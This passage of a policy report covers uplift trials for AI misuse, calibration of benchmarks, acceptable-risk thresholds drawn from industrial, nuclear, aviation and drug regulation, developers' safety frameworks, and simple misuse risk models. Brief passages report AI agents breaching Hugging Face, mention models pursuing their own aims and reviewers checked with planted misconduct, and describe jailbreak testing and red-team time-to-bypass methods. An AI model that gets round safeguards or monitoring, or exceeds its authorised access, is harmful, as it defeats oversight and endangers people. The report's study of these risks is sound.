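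A laboratory trial can therefore inform a release decision only if the developer delays the release or gives researchers an earlier version of the model. Delay is easiest to justify for a model with downloadable weights, because the developer can't withdraw the weights once they are released. A company that runs the model on its own computers can release it with strict safeguards and use the trial to decide whether to relax them. METR advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them, and to consider in advance which results would trigger their use.

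### Preparing in advance and testing the previous model

Organisers could save time by recruiting and screening a pool of participants before a model is ready. But people who have spent eight weeks in a laboratory are no longer novices, so each novice trial needs new participants. Two trials a year, each with two groups of 320 people, would use up 1,280 novices. A standing pool would work better for experts, who could take part again with new tasks. METR wants researchers to begin piloting trials with experts now. SecureBio guesses that the first attackers to benefit from AI will be people who could almost have succeeded without it.

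A protocol agreed in advance would save time as well. The 33 guidelines in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* could serve as a template. An ethics board might review the design once, before the model is named. Using the same protocol for several models would also make their results easier to compare.

METR proposes running trials about every six months, separately from product releases. A developer could then apply the latest result to a newer model if the result left a safety margin. Suppose the developer decides that a 20% success rate among novices would be unacceptable, and a trial of the previous model finds 8%, with a confidence interval that reaches 14%. That leaves a margin of 6 percentage points for any improvement in the newer model.

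The margin is of little use if nobody knows how many points that improvement adds. It also helps only with reassuring results, which can stop being valid when the next model comes out. An alarming result stays valid for longer, as a reader of SecureBio's essay pointed out, because a more capable model presumably gives at least as much help. After an alarming result, the developer needs to know whether its safeguards work, which it can test without another uplift trial. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) likewise argues that repeating a full study after every release is often unnecessary, and that the effort should depend on how sensitive and important the claim is.

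### Calibrating cheap tests against trials

Researchers could estimate uplift between trials from benchmark scores. SecureBio calls suitable measures "correlates of uplift", by analogy with the immune measurements that vaccine researchers use to estimate protection. Suppose researchers have run the same trial on four models:

| Model | Benchmark score | Uplift in the trial |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 3 points |
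| B | 30% | 6 points |
| C | 40% | 10 points |
| D | 50% | 13 points |

The straight line that best fits these results is:

uplift ≈ 0.34 × benchmark score − 3.9

If a new model scores 45%, the line predicts an uplift of about 11 points. The developer has some reason to rely on this estimate because the score lies between those of models C and D. If the next model scores 70%, the line predicts about 20 points, but no trial has covered a model that strong. The true uplift could be much higher if the model now prevents the mistake that used to end most attempts, or lower if the remaining obstacle is manual skill, so the developer would need a new trial.

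Vaccaro and colleagues propose a formula of this kind that uses several benchmarks. They would reserve human trials for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift exceeds a set threshold. A formula with many benchmarks needs many trials, because a formula with as many adjustable numbers as trials can fit past results perfectly and still predict new ones badly.

Real results would also be much less tidy than the table. With 73 people per group, a rise from 5% to 15% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. Anthropic's own trials, which Vaccaro and colleagues list, show a similar problem. On a virus-reconstruction task, the uplift ratio rose from 1.32 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5, the kind of series that calibration requires. But for plans to acquire biological weapons, Sonnet 3.7's ratio was 2.1 in its own system card and 1.5 in the next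 card. Given a difference that large for a single model, the small gap between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 could easily be noise.

There are still too few good trials for calibration. SecureBio considers Hong's the only one that is large enough, and its participants could switch between models from three companies, so it provides at most one data point. A trial could provide more by giving one group an older model and another group a newer one, then comparing both with the same control group.

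A single trial can still help researchers choose what to test. Hong's participants often received wrong DNA sequences, so researchers can check whether a newer model makes the same mistake. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend building repeatable benchmarks from such failures, possibly through a consortium. Such a benchmark can show that one obstacle is gone, but not what would have stopped the participant next.

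Any calibration will need renewing, even if new models stay within the tested range, because developers may train models to do well on the benchmark and users may get better at working with AI. Smaller human studies can give some warning of these changes. Zhang and colleagues tested novices on computer-based tasks without a laboratory, but the ten participants in the written tests still took two months.

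The LessWrong forum post *We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes a faster method for software. Engineers would complete about 50 tasks averaging an hour each, at a cost of roughly $10,000 for each new model. Comparing engineers who use the new model with engineers who use its predecessor would show what the new model added, but the method depends on tasks that people can finish quickly.

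### When agents do most of the work

Human trials become less informative as the person contributes less to the result. Suppose novices succeed at a computer-based task 5% of the time alone and 58% with a model, while the model alone succeeds 60% of the time. The uplift is large, but testing the model alone would have given almost the same success rate at far lower cost. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest dividing the joint success rate by the higher of the two separate rates, which here gives 58/60, or about 0.97. A figure below 1 means the person added nothing.

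Before paying for a large trial, developers could run a small one comparing an AI agent working alone with people using the agent. If people improve the result, a test of the agent alone understates the danger. If they don't, a human trial can still show whether a novice can give the agent a workable goal and do the tasks it can't, such as handling biological materials. In cybersecurity, where the agent may not need such help, a trial would mainly show how many more people could start an attack.

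Uplift is the wrong measure for a model that pursues its own aims, because there is no attacker to help. Behavioural tests and records of real incidents are more relevant. Researchers could still study the people who are supposed to stop such a model, for example by planting misconduct in an agent's work and measuring how often reviewers notice it.

Human trials can also measure how much AI speeds up AI research, but it is getting harder to recruit a control group. The LessWrong post quotes METR's observation that software developers decline to take part, or hold back tasks, if they might have to work without AI. Those who still agree may be unusual. Comparing two generations of models avoids this problem but measures only the newer model's gain over the older one.

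Other harms fall on ordinary users. Bo and colleagues point to large experiments on emotional reliance on AI and on sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter people or agree with them. Human studies suit these risks better than weapons risks because researchers can recruit the people who might be harmed instead of stand-ins for attackers. But these experiments can harm participants, so researchers need a plan for stopping them early.

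## What is an acceptable-risk threshold, and has anyone set one for AI?

A risk threshold is a limit on how likely a given harm may be, for example "no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 50 people". Regulators of factories, nuclear plants and aircraft have published limits of this kind for decades. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have not published one for their models. Their frameworks describe what a dangerous model could do, and company leaders then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

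### Why a capability threshold does not limit the risk

Anthropic's CB-1 threshold concerns only how much a model can help a novice. The chance that anyone dies as a result also depends on how many people try, whether they get past the safeguards, whether they can obtain materials and how deadly the weapon is.

Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of success from 1% to 5%, enough to cross the threshold. If ten people a year make an attempt with its help, the model adds an average of 0.4 successful attacks a year. If strict access controls cut that to one person every hundred years, the model adds 0.0004 a year. The capability is the same in both cases, but the risk differs by a factor of 1,000.

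A model below the threshold can also be more dangerous than one above it. If it raises an attack's chance of success only from 1% to 1.5%, but 100 people a year use it to attempt one, it adds 0.5 successful attacks a year.

OpenAI, for example, released GPT-6 Astra despite its Critical rating in cybersecurity, judging in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model's safeguards were good enough. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks for cyber misuse, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, and other safeguards may stop some of the remaining 8.5%. But OpenAI did not say what refusal rate would have been too low, or what chance of a serious attack it was willing to accept.

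### Limits in industry, nuclear power and aviation

The UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, set out its limits in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It generally considers a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 intolerable for a worker. For members of the public, who have the risk imposed on them, the limit is 1 in 10,000. HSE regards a yearly risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

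Between those levels, an operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which means adopting a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Suppose a measure would halve the yearly chance of an accident that kills 50 people, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000, for 20 years. It would prevent 50 × 1/20,000 × 20 = 0.05 deaths on average. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the benefit is £100,000. The operator would probably still have to adopt the measure if it cost £150,000, because a cost 1.5 times the benefit is unlikely to count as grossly disproportionate.

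The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tied its 1986 safety goals to the risks people already face. For someone living near a nuclear plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the total risk of death from other accidents. The NRC applied the same percentage to cancer deaths. If the ordinary risk of accidental death is 5 in 10,000 a year, the plant should add no more than 1 in 2 million a year.

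Nobody can observe a rate that low, so the NRC also uses targets that engineers can estimate. Damage to the reactor core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation, and a large early release of radioactive material less than once in 100,000 years. Like capability thresholds, these targets concern a step on the way to harm. But the NRC can relate its targets to a stated limit on deaths, and AI developers have published no such limit.

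In aviation, American and European regulators expect each failure that could destroy a large airliner to have an average probability below one in a billion per flight hour. No single fault may cause such a failure. According to European guidance, serious accidents historically occurred about once per million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused about 10% of them, or one per 10 million hours. The regulators assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided that rate equally among them, which gives one in a billion for each.

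### Should a larger disaster have a stricter limit?

HSE has a separate limit for large accidents. It considers the risk from a major industrial site intolerable if an accident that kills at least 50 people is likelier than 1 in 5,000 a year. Regulators can extend a point like this to accidents of every size with a frequency-severity curve:

F(N) ≤ C / Nᵃ

F(N) is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least N people. The constant C sets how strict the limit is overall, and the exponent a sets how quickly the permitted frequency falls as the number of deaths rises. For a curve through HSE's point, C is 50/5,000 = 0.01 if a = 1, and 50²/5,000 = 0.5 if a = 2.

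| Deaths (at least) | Yearly limit if a = 1 | Yearly limit if a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 500 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 5,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 50 million |
| 5 million | 1 in 500 million | 1 in 50 trillion |

Suppose engineers estimate that a chemical plant each year has a 1 in 20,000 chance of killing at least 50 people, a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing at least 500, and a 1 in a million chance of killing at least 5,000. The plant meets every limit in the middle column. With a = 2, it fails at 500 and 5,000 deaths, and to meet the 5,000-death limit the operator would have to make such an accident 50 times rarer.

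When a = 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be ten times rarer, so the permitted expected deaths (frequency multiplied by number of deaths) are the same for large and small accidents. When a is greater than 1, the regulator is averse to large disasters and accepts fewer expected deaths from them than from small accidents. Dutch authorities have used a = 2 as a guideline for hazardous plants.

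Someone who thinks every death matters equally could object to a = 2. A regulator could reply that a disaster does damage that the death toll leaves out, for example by overwhelming hospitals or destroying a whole community. The choice of a would matter more for AI than for a chemical plant, because some AI threat models involve millions of deaths. At 5 million deaths, the two limits in the table differ by a factor of 100,000, and the stricter one is far too low for anyone to verify.

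### Medicines and the weighing of benefits

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has no fixed limit on how many deaths a drug may cause. It considers how serious the disease is, what other treatments exist, how much the drug helps, and whether doctors can manage its risks. A side effect that would rule out a headache pill may be acceptable in a cancer drug.

For example, the makers of natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis, suspended sales in 2005 after a few patients developed a rare brain infection that is often fatal. The risk in the trials was about 1 in 1,000. The FDA let the drug return in 2006, with a programme that registers patients and monitors them for the infection. The drug was as dangerous as before, but the FDA judged that the benefit justified the risk for patients under supervision.

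AI developers make a similar judgement when they give a powerful model only to vetted users. But patients who take natalizumab can accept the risk for themselves, and they receive the benefit. An engineered epidemic could kill people who had never used the model and had no say in its release, so HSE's stricter limit for the public is a closer precedent.

### What the developers' frameworks contain now

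| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Triggers | Help with known or novel chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | High and Critical levels in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | "Critical" levels for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research; lower "tracked" levels in some fields |
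| What the company must judge | Whether the benefits justify the risks | Whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Whether the remaining risk is at an "acceptable level" |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a board committee | An internal governance function |
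| Limit on the probability of harm | None | None | None |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains several numbers, but they describe capabilities. For example, a model reaches the automated research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other way to reach that threshold is the doubling in the pace of progress that Anthropic and METR disagreed about.

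Anthropic's recommendation for known weapons comes closer to a risk threshold. Under it, a developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm". This standard limits the increase in probability, but it uses the word "significantly" where a regulator might use a number. Anthropic expects to meet the standard but does not guarantee it.

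Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". Anthropic dropped that promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following those recommendations on its own.

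Anthropic's reason was that the total risk depends on every developer. If a careful developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer could no longer do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

Anthropic still commits to delaying development in some circumstances. It would delay if it had, or would soon have, a highly capable model and had clear evidence that no competitor was close. It would also delay if it had strong evidence that every competitor with such a model could make a strong case for safety, while its own protections were worse. Both conditions are hard to meet because Anthropic would need to know a great deal about its rivals.

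*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI policy research institute GovAI, concluded that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep, but that the overall effect would depend on how Anthropic implements the changes and how other companies react. The old promise was hard to enforce because Anthropic had never defined "acceptable", but it gave critics a standard that didn't depend on competitors. Critics can now use Anthropic's risk reports instead, in which the company has promised to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to total risk.

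OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for complying with frontier AI laws, uses a lower level of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident. In that document, OpenAI says it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It therefore appears to have at least rough estimates it could compare with a limit, but its rule for accepting a risk refers only to "acceptable levels" and "appropriate safety margins".

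OpenAI has also moved away from grading the risk itself. In the first version of its framework, OpenAI (2023) scored the risk that remained after safeguards and allowed deployment only if the score was medium or lower. In version 2, it dropped the low and medium levels and instead judges whether safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. Both tests are qualitative, but only the first set a maximum level of risk.

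Even without a risk limit, a capability threshold can force a company to act. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and that monitoring was using roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. OpenAI took these measures partly because its agents had breached Hugging Face in July. It concluded that it needed a broader approach than its current framework and promised to revise the framework.

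Under version 2 of the framework, OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The company described Astra's new safeguards in detail and judged them sufficient. Since the framework has no measurable standard for "sufficient", an outsider can check that OpenAI added protections but not whether they are enough.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is the most explicit about how a company accepts a risk. Testers use "alert thresholds" to flag a model that might reach a critical level before its next full assessment. If the model is below every critical and tracked level, Google DeepMind judges the risk acceptable. If the model has reached a level for misuse, the company considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, how often such harm has happened before, and what rival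 models already offer. It requires this assessment of safeguards for misuse levels only for external release.

The rule is partly circular, since a risk is acceptable if Google DeepMind judges that safeguards have made it so. The company acknowledges that its assessments will often be somewhat subjective. It wants safeguards to be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation". British safety law also weighs cost against risk, but it requires a company to reduce a risk unless the cost is grossly disproportionate, a preference for safety that Google DeepMind does not state.

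The framework has become more detailed. Google DeepMind (2025) added explicit decisions about whether a risk is acceptable, and in April 2026 it introduced the tracked levels to catch significant risks earlier. The newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* described the April version as an improvement but said that its new governance section was thin and that the framework still relied on internal judgement.

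### How outsiders rate the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, found that thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable conditions.

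They also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best-scoring company on each criterion. It would score 54% overall and 75% for governance, but only 39% for analysing and evaluating risk, the category that includes risk tolerance. Companies could thus improve their governance a lot by copying one another, but no company in the industry yet has a good definition of tolerable risk to copy.

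These scores measure what companies commit to on paper, not the quality of the commitments or whether companies keep them, and a different assessor might score the same text differently. The criteria also assume that a good framework states a limit on probability and severity, so someone who rejects numerical limits would not accept the low scores as evidence of a fault. The scores predate the 2026 versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks, which still contain no probability limit and would be unlikely to score much better on that point.

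### The case for a number

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give an example of a risk threshold a company could set: the likelihood that cybercriminals use its system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. They consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore recommend that companies set a risk threshold, use it to choose their capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a system. As risk estimates improve, the risk threshold could inform release decisions more directly. They think regulators are the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds.

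This resembles the NRC's use of core damage as a target. A developer would still test whether a model can help a novice, but would also have to explain why that amount of help, with the planned safeguards, keeps the chance of mass deaths below the limit.

Stelling and colleagues add that a company without a stated limit still has one in practice, because it stops adding safeguards at some point, but outsiders can't see what it is. A published limit would also let them see when a company weakens its standard. Readers would notice if a framework's limit changed from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, but a company can change what it means by "acceptable" without editing the text.

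They want companies to turn the limit into pairs of conditions. If a model scores above a set level on a dangerous task, its safeguards must also reach a set level, and the company should use a risk model to explain why that level is enough. If OpenAI had published such a pair, readers could have compared Astra's 91.5% refusal rate with the required rate.

### Would the numbers mean anything?

Critics can object that nobody knows the probability of an AI-enabled catastrophe well enough to compare it with a limit. Suppose an estimate is the product of five quantities, and each could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. In the worst case, the estimate would be wrong by a factor of 3⁵ = 243. If the estimate were 1 in 100,000, the true probability could be anywhere from about 1 in 400 to 1 in 24 million. A company could also choose assumptions that bring its estimate just below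 the limit, and readers might mistake that estimate for a measurement.

Anthropic's experience with a much simpler number supports this objection. Its original policy called for a margin equivalent to a sixfold increase in scale between its tests and a capability threshold. A year later, as Anthropic (2026) records in its policy updates, the company admitted that its tests in one field had not been designed to establish that margin and that it could not predict the margin with confidence using its techniques. It removed the figure. A developer that can't say how far a model is from a capability will find it even harder to estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

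But a company that concludes that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk has also made a judgement about probability. That judgement is just as uncertain, even if the wording doesn't show it. A developer could publish the whole range of estimates and require its upper end to stay below the limit. With a range as wide as the one above, a limit of 1 in 10,000 would rule out a model whose central estimate was 1 in 100,000.

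People who favour strict limits would accept that result, because a developer that can't show its model is safe enough has a reason to wait. Others would reply that a rule no developer can satisfy will be ignored or repealed. Koessler and colleagues' proposal partly avoids this problem by using the estimate to set tests in advance rather than to decide each release. The developer would still have to defend the estimate, but a single uncertain calculation would not automatically block a model.

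### Benefits and competitors

A limit on risk alone could also block a model that does more good than harm. A model like Astra can help defenders find and fix security flaws before attackers use them, so withholding it could leave some systems less safe. Anthropic's policy accounts for this by requiring the company to explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks.

HSE's approach shows that a regulator can set an upper limit on risk and still weigh costs and benefits. Below the limit, the cost of further precautions helps determine how much more an operator must do, but above it, ordinary benefits don't make the risk acceptable. The FDA accepts larger risks from drugs with larger benefits, but patients can refuse a drug. The benefits of AI are therefore a better argument for a flexible rule on moderate risks than for having no upper limit, especially if most of the people at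 risk have not agreed to the risk.

The frameworks also differ in how far they let a company rely on what competitors do. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but only if this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Anthropic needs explicit approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with oversight of the company, if a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to proceed. Google DeepMind includes rival models among the factors it considers.

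Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could let standards fall across the industry. Anthropic's argument about competition is a reason not to promise a unilateral pause, but the company could still give a figure for the most risk it thinks the whole industry should impose, and admit that it may go ahead even if the total is higher. Its recommendations for the industry call for a "strong argument" but give no such figure.

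### What carries over from older industries

An AI regulator could borrow the structure of these older systems but not their figures. It could set an upper limit that benefits can't override, require developers to keep reducing risk below that limit as long as the cost is reasonable, and derive practical tests from a stated limit on harm. HSE's 1 in 5,000 applies to accidents at one industrial site, so it would make little sense as a limit for a model that millions of people use around the world.

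Aviation regulators could derive a risk limit from a record of real accidents. AI has no comparable record of catastrophes, and experience alone could not show that a very low limit had been met. To be 95% confident that a yearly risk is below 1 in 10,000, an observer would need about 30,000 years of operation without a catastrophe. Nuclear engineers have the same problem, but they can estimate the risk of an accident by combining data on how often pumps, valves and power supplies fail. AI developers can measure how often a classifier misses a harmful request, but attackers look for the misses, so a rate measured on ordinary attempts may not hold.

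The NRC had a similar difficulty when it set its 1986 safety goals. It left out sabotage and the theft of nuclear material because it had no basis for measuring those risks. The nuclear goals are therefore a better precedent for accidents with AI than for terrorism, which is the threat most of the biological thresholds address.

An airliner also keeps much the same design for decades, and regulators have to approve significant changes. AI developers replace their models within weeks or months, and users can connect a model to tools its developer never tested. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company would like this to become a full safety case, an evidence-based argument like those used in other safety-critical industries. But it expects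 that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. A developer could partly compensate by leaving a wider safety margin and by making each approval expire when the model or its tools change substantially.

A nuclear plant has a licensed operator that is responsible for the whole site and can shut it down. A company that serves a model from its own computers has similar control unless someone steals the weights. The developer of an open-weight model gives up that control, so a risk limit would have to cover everything that might happen after the release.

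Several developers also contribute to the same total risk. Aviation regulators divided their limit among 100 possible failures in one aircraft, but nobody has the authority to divide a limit among the world's AI companies. If the public were willing to accept a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000 from the whole industry, ten developers with equal shares would each be allowed 1 in a million. A company that set its own limit at 1 in 100,000 could believe it was meeting the public's standard while using up the whole industry's allowance.

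## What evidence would turn test results into an estimate of risk?

To compare a model with a limit on the probability of harm, a developer has to estimate that probability, and no single test provides it. A virology score or an uplift trial measures one factor, but the probability also depends on the people who want to cause harm and the safeguards meant to stop them. A simple risk model combines these factors and makes it easier to see which ones nobody has measured.

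### A simple model of misuse

Suppose that N people or groups attempt an attack each year. Each attempt succeeds with probability p₀ without the AI model and p₁ with its help. Safeguards fail in a share s of the attempts, so H = s × N attempts get the model's help. If the attempts are independent of one another:

chance of at least one success in a year = 1 − (1 − p₀)ᴺ⁻ᴴ × (1 − p₁)ᴴ

The average number of extra successes a year is N × s × (p₁ − p₀), where p₁ − p₀ is the uplift. A developer that knows only the uplift still has to estimate N and s, and it needs different evidence for each.

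| Quantity | Evidence that informs it |
|---|---|
| Attempts a year (N) | Records of past plots, including failed and abandoned ones; police and intelligence files |
| Success without the model (p₀) | Control groups in uplift trials; past attacks; expert judgement on steps that no trial covers |
| Success with the model (p₁) | The model groups in uplift trials; capability tests; exercises with experts |
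| Share of attempts that get help (s) | Jailbreak tests; checks on account holders; monitoring of real use; security of the weights |
| Harm from each success | Past epidemics, accidents and cyberattacks |

The numbers in this example are invented. With 20 attempts a year and a success rate of 0.1% per attempt without the model, the chance of at least one success in a year is about 2.0%. If the model helps with every attempt and raises the success rate to 0.3%, the chance is about 5.8%. If safeguards block the model's help in all but 4 of the 20 attempts, the chance is about 2.8%. The next table gives the results for ten times fewer and ten times more attempts.

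| Attempts a year | No model | A fifth of attempts get help | Every attempt gets help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 200 | 18% | 24% | 45% |

With 20 attempts, the estimated risk is 2.0% with perfect safeguards and 5.8% with none. If the number of attempts could be ten times lower or higher, the estimate in the middle column ranges from 0.3% to 24%. A better uplift trial would narrow this range very little. If it found a success rate of 0.2% with the model instead of 0.3%, the estimate for 20 attempts would fall only from 2.8% to 2.4%.

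The number of attempts is the largest source of uncertainty in the estimate because researchers can narrow the success rates by running trials, but no trial can measure how many people want to commit mass murder. A tenfold error in both success rates would change the estimate about as much as a tenfold error in the number of attempts.

The quantities can also affect one another. If news of a capable model doubled the number of attempts to 40 and a fifth of them still got help, the yearly chance would rise from 2.8% to about 5.5% with no change in uplift. Safeguards may also fail for many attackers at once. If someone publishes a universal jailbreak, which works on almost any request, all 20 attempts could get help in the same year.

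### Safeguards that cost time

A persistent attacker may get help eventually, so treating each attempt as either helped or not helped is crude. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) measures safeguards by the time it takes to get past them. The developer pays a red team, people who play the attacker, to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and records how many hours they need. It separately measures the time needed to replace banned accounts and adds that to the total. Threat experts estimate how long attackers are willing to keep going, and how their chance of success grows with time spent, with and without the unprotected model.

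If an attacker with the unprotected model would need three months to reach a given chance of success, and safeguards add another three, some attackers will give up during the delay. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates that about 32% of would-be bioterrorists who put in a month of work would continue for three months, and 16% for six. On those figures, the delay would halve the number who reach that chance of success. The six-month estimate has a range of 7% to 40%, so the benefit of the delay is uncertain.

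This method makes clear how jailbreak test results contribute to a risk estimate. It works badly for harms that need only a few requests or a few days, because attackers then spend little time working around the safeguards and are less likely to give up.

### What a clean test can prove

If testers find no failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on the true failure rate is about 3/n. This limit is the failure rate p at which the chance of seeing no failures, (1 − p)ⁿ, falls to 5%. The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, 2.996, rounded up. For ten trials the rule gives 30%, slightly above the exact 26%, but it is very close for larger numbers of trials.

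A safeguard that blocks 300 attacks in a row probably fails less than 1% of the time, and one that blocks 3,000 in a row probably fails less than 0.1% of the time. Showing a failure rate below one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure. The trials would also have to be representative of real attacks, because three million rewordings of a jailbreak that doesn't work are poor evidence about one that nobody has tried yet.

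A developer can establish a low failure rate with fewer trials by testing each layer of safeguards separately. If three layers each block all 300 attacks in a test, each probably fails less than 1% of the time, and if their failures are independent, all three would fail together less than once in a million attacks. That takes 900 trials, but the result depends entirely on the layers failing independently. An input strange enough to get past one classifier may well get past the next, so the developer should test each later layer on attacks that got past the earlier ones.

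Small numbers of attempts are just as much of a problem when a model succeeds. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers strengthen safeguards once a model completes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10 attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate from about 3% to 56%. In practice, a single completion is enough to meet the proposed threshold. But a model with a true rate of 5% would fail all ten attempts about 60% of the time, so ten failures would not show that a model is below the threshold.

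### Forecasts of biological risk

Where there is no data, researchers have asked people to forecast. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% assuming AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

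The experts thought precautions could undo most of such an increase. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, gives a median forecast of 1.25% if AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The median falls to 0.4% if developers also keep their models' weights private and protect the models against jailbreaks, and the law requires DNA-synthesis companies to screen customers and orders. Together, these precautions would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk.

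Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers meant that the risk was already five times their baseline. Yet when the Forecasting Research Institute later surveyed 77 forecasters in connection with the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, the median for 2028 was still 0.3%. The comparison is rough, because the panels were different and the later question also counted outbreaks that cause $1 trillion of damage. But it suggests that a forecast of how people would react to a test result may be a poor guide to what they believe once the result arrives.

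The median also doesn't show how widely the forecasters disagreed. In the later survey, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less and a quarter put it at 1% or more, a 200-fold gap. After learning that novices had gained little from AI in the laboratory, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and 9 raised them. The median fell to 0.2%. The estimates also moved closer together, but the forecasters had seen one another's numbers, so some may simply have moved towards the group.

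Righetti, of GovAI, instead estimated the risk by multiplying several factors. The estimate covers only lone attackers and very small groups who try to start an epidemic. It starts with the number of people who have a given level of education and enough money. It multiplies this by the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, the share who could also do it outside one, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack kills at least 10,000 people, and the number of deaths that would follow.

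In the AI scenario, a trial has found that a model raises the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus by 10 percentage points, and judges have rated attack plans made with its help as satisfactory. The scenario includes no safeguards. The table gives 90% ranges in brackets.

| | Baseline | AI scenario |
|---|---|---|
| People able to make a known virus | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.9 million) |
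| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%) |
| The same chance, median of 11 reviewers | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
| Expected deaths a year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |

Righetti's model is a rare example of estimating deaths from a trial result. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, slightly fewer novices finished the core tasks with AI than without it, which gives no sign of a rise as large as Righetti's scenario assumes. But the trial's tasks and participants differed from those in the scenario, and its AI models dated from mid-2025.

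The reviewers were six experts and five superforecasters. Their medians were close to Righetti's estimates, but they had read those estimates in a draft, which may have pulled their answers closer. Some reviewers disagreed so much that their 90% ranges did not overlap.

Much of the uncertainty concerns how many people would try. For biologists with doctorates, Righetti's range is 0.03 to 3 per million a year. Public records are a weak guide because they omit plots that the police stopped quietly or the plotters abandoned. Public US cases involving the poison ricin suggest about 0.3 a year, but some specialists told Righetti that the true number of people with the intention was above ten.

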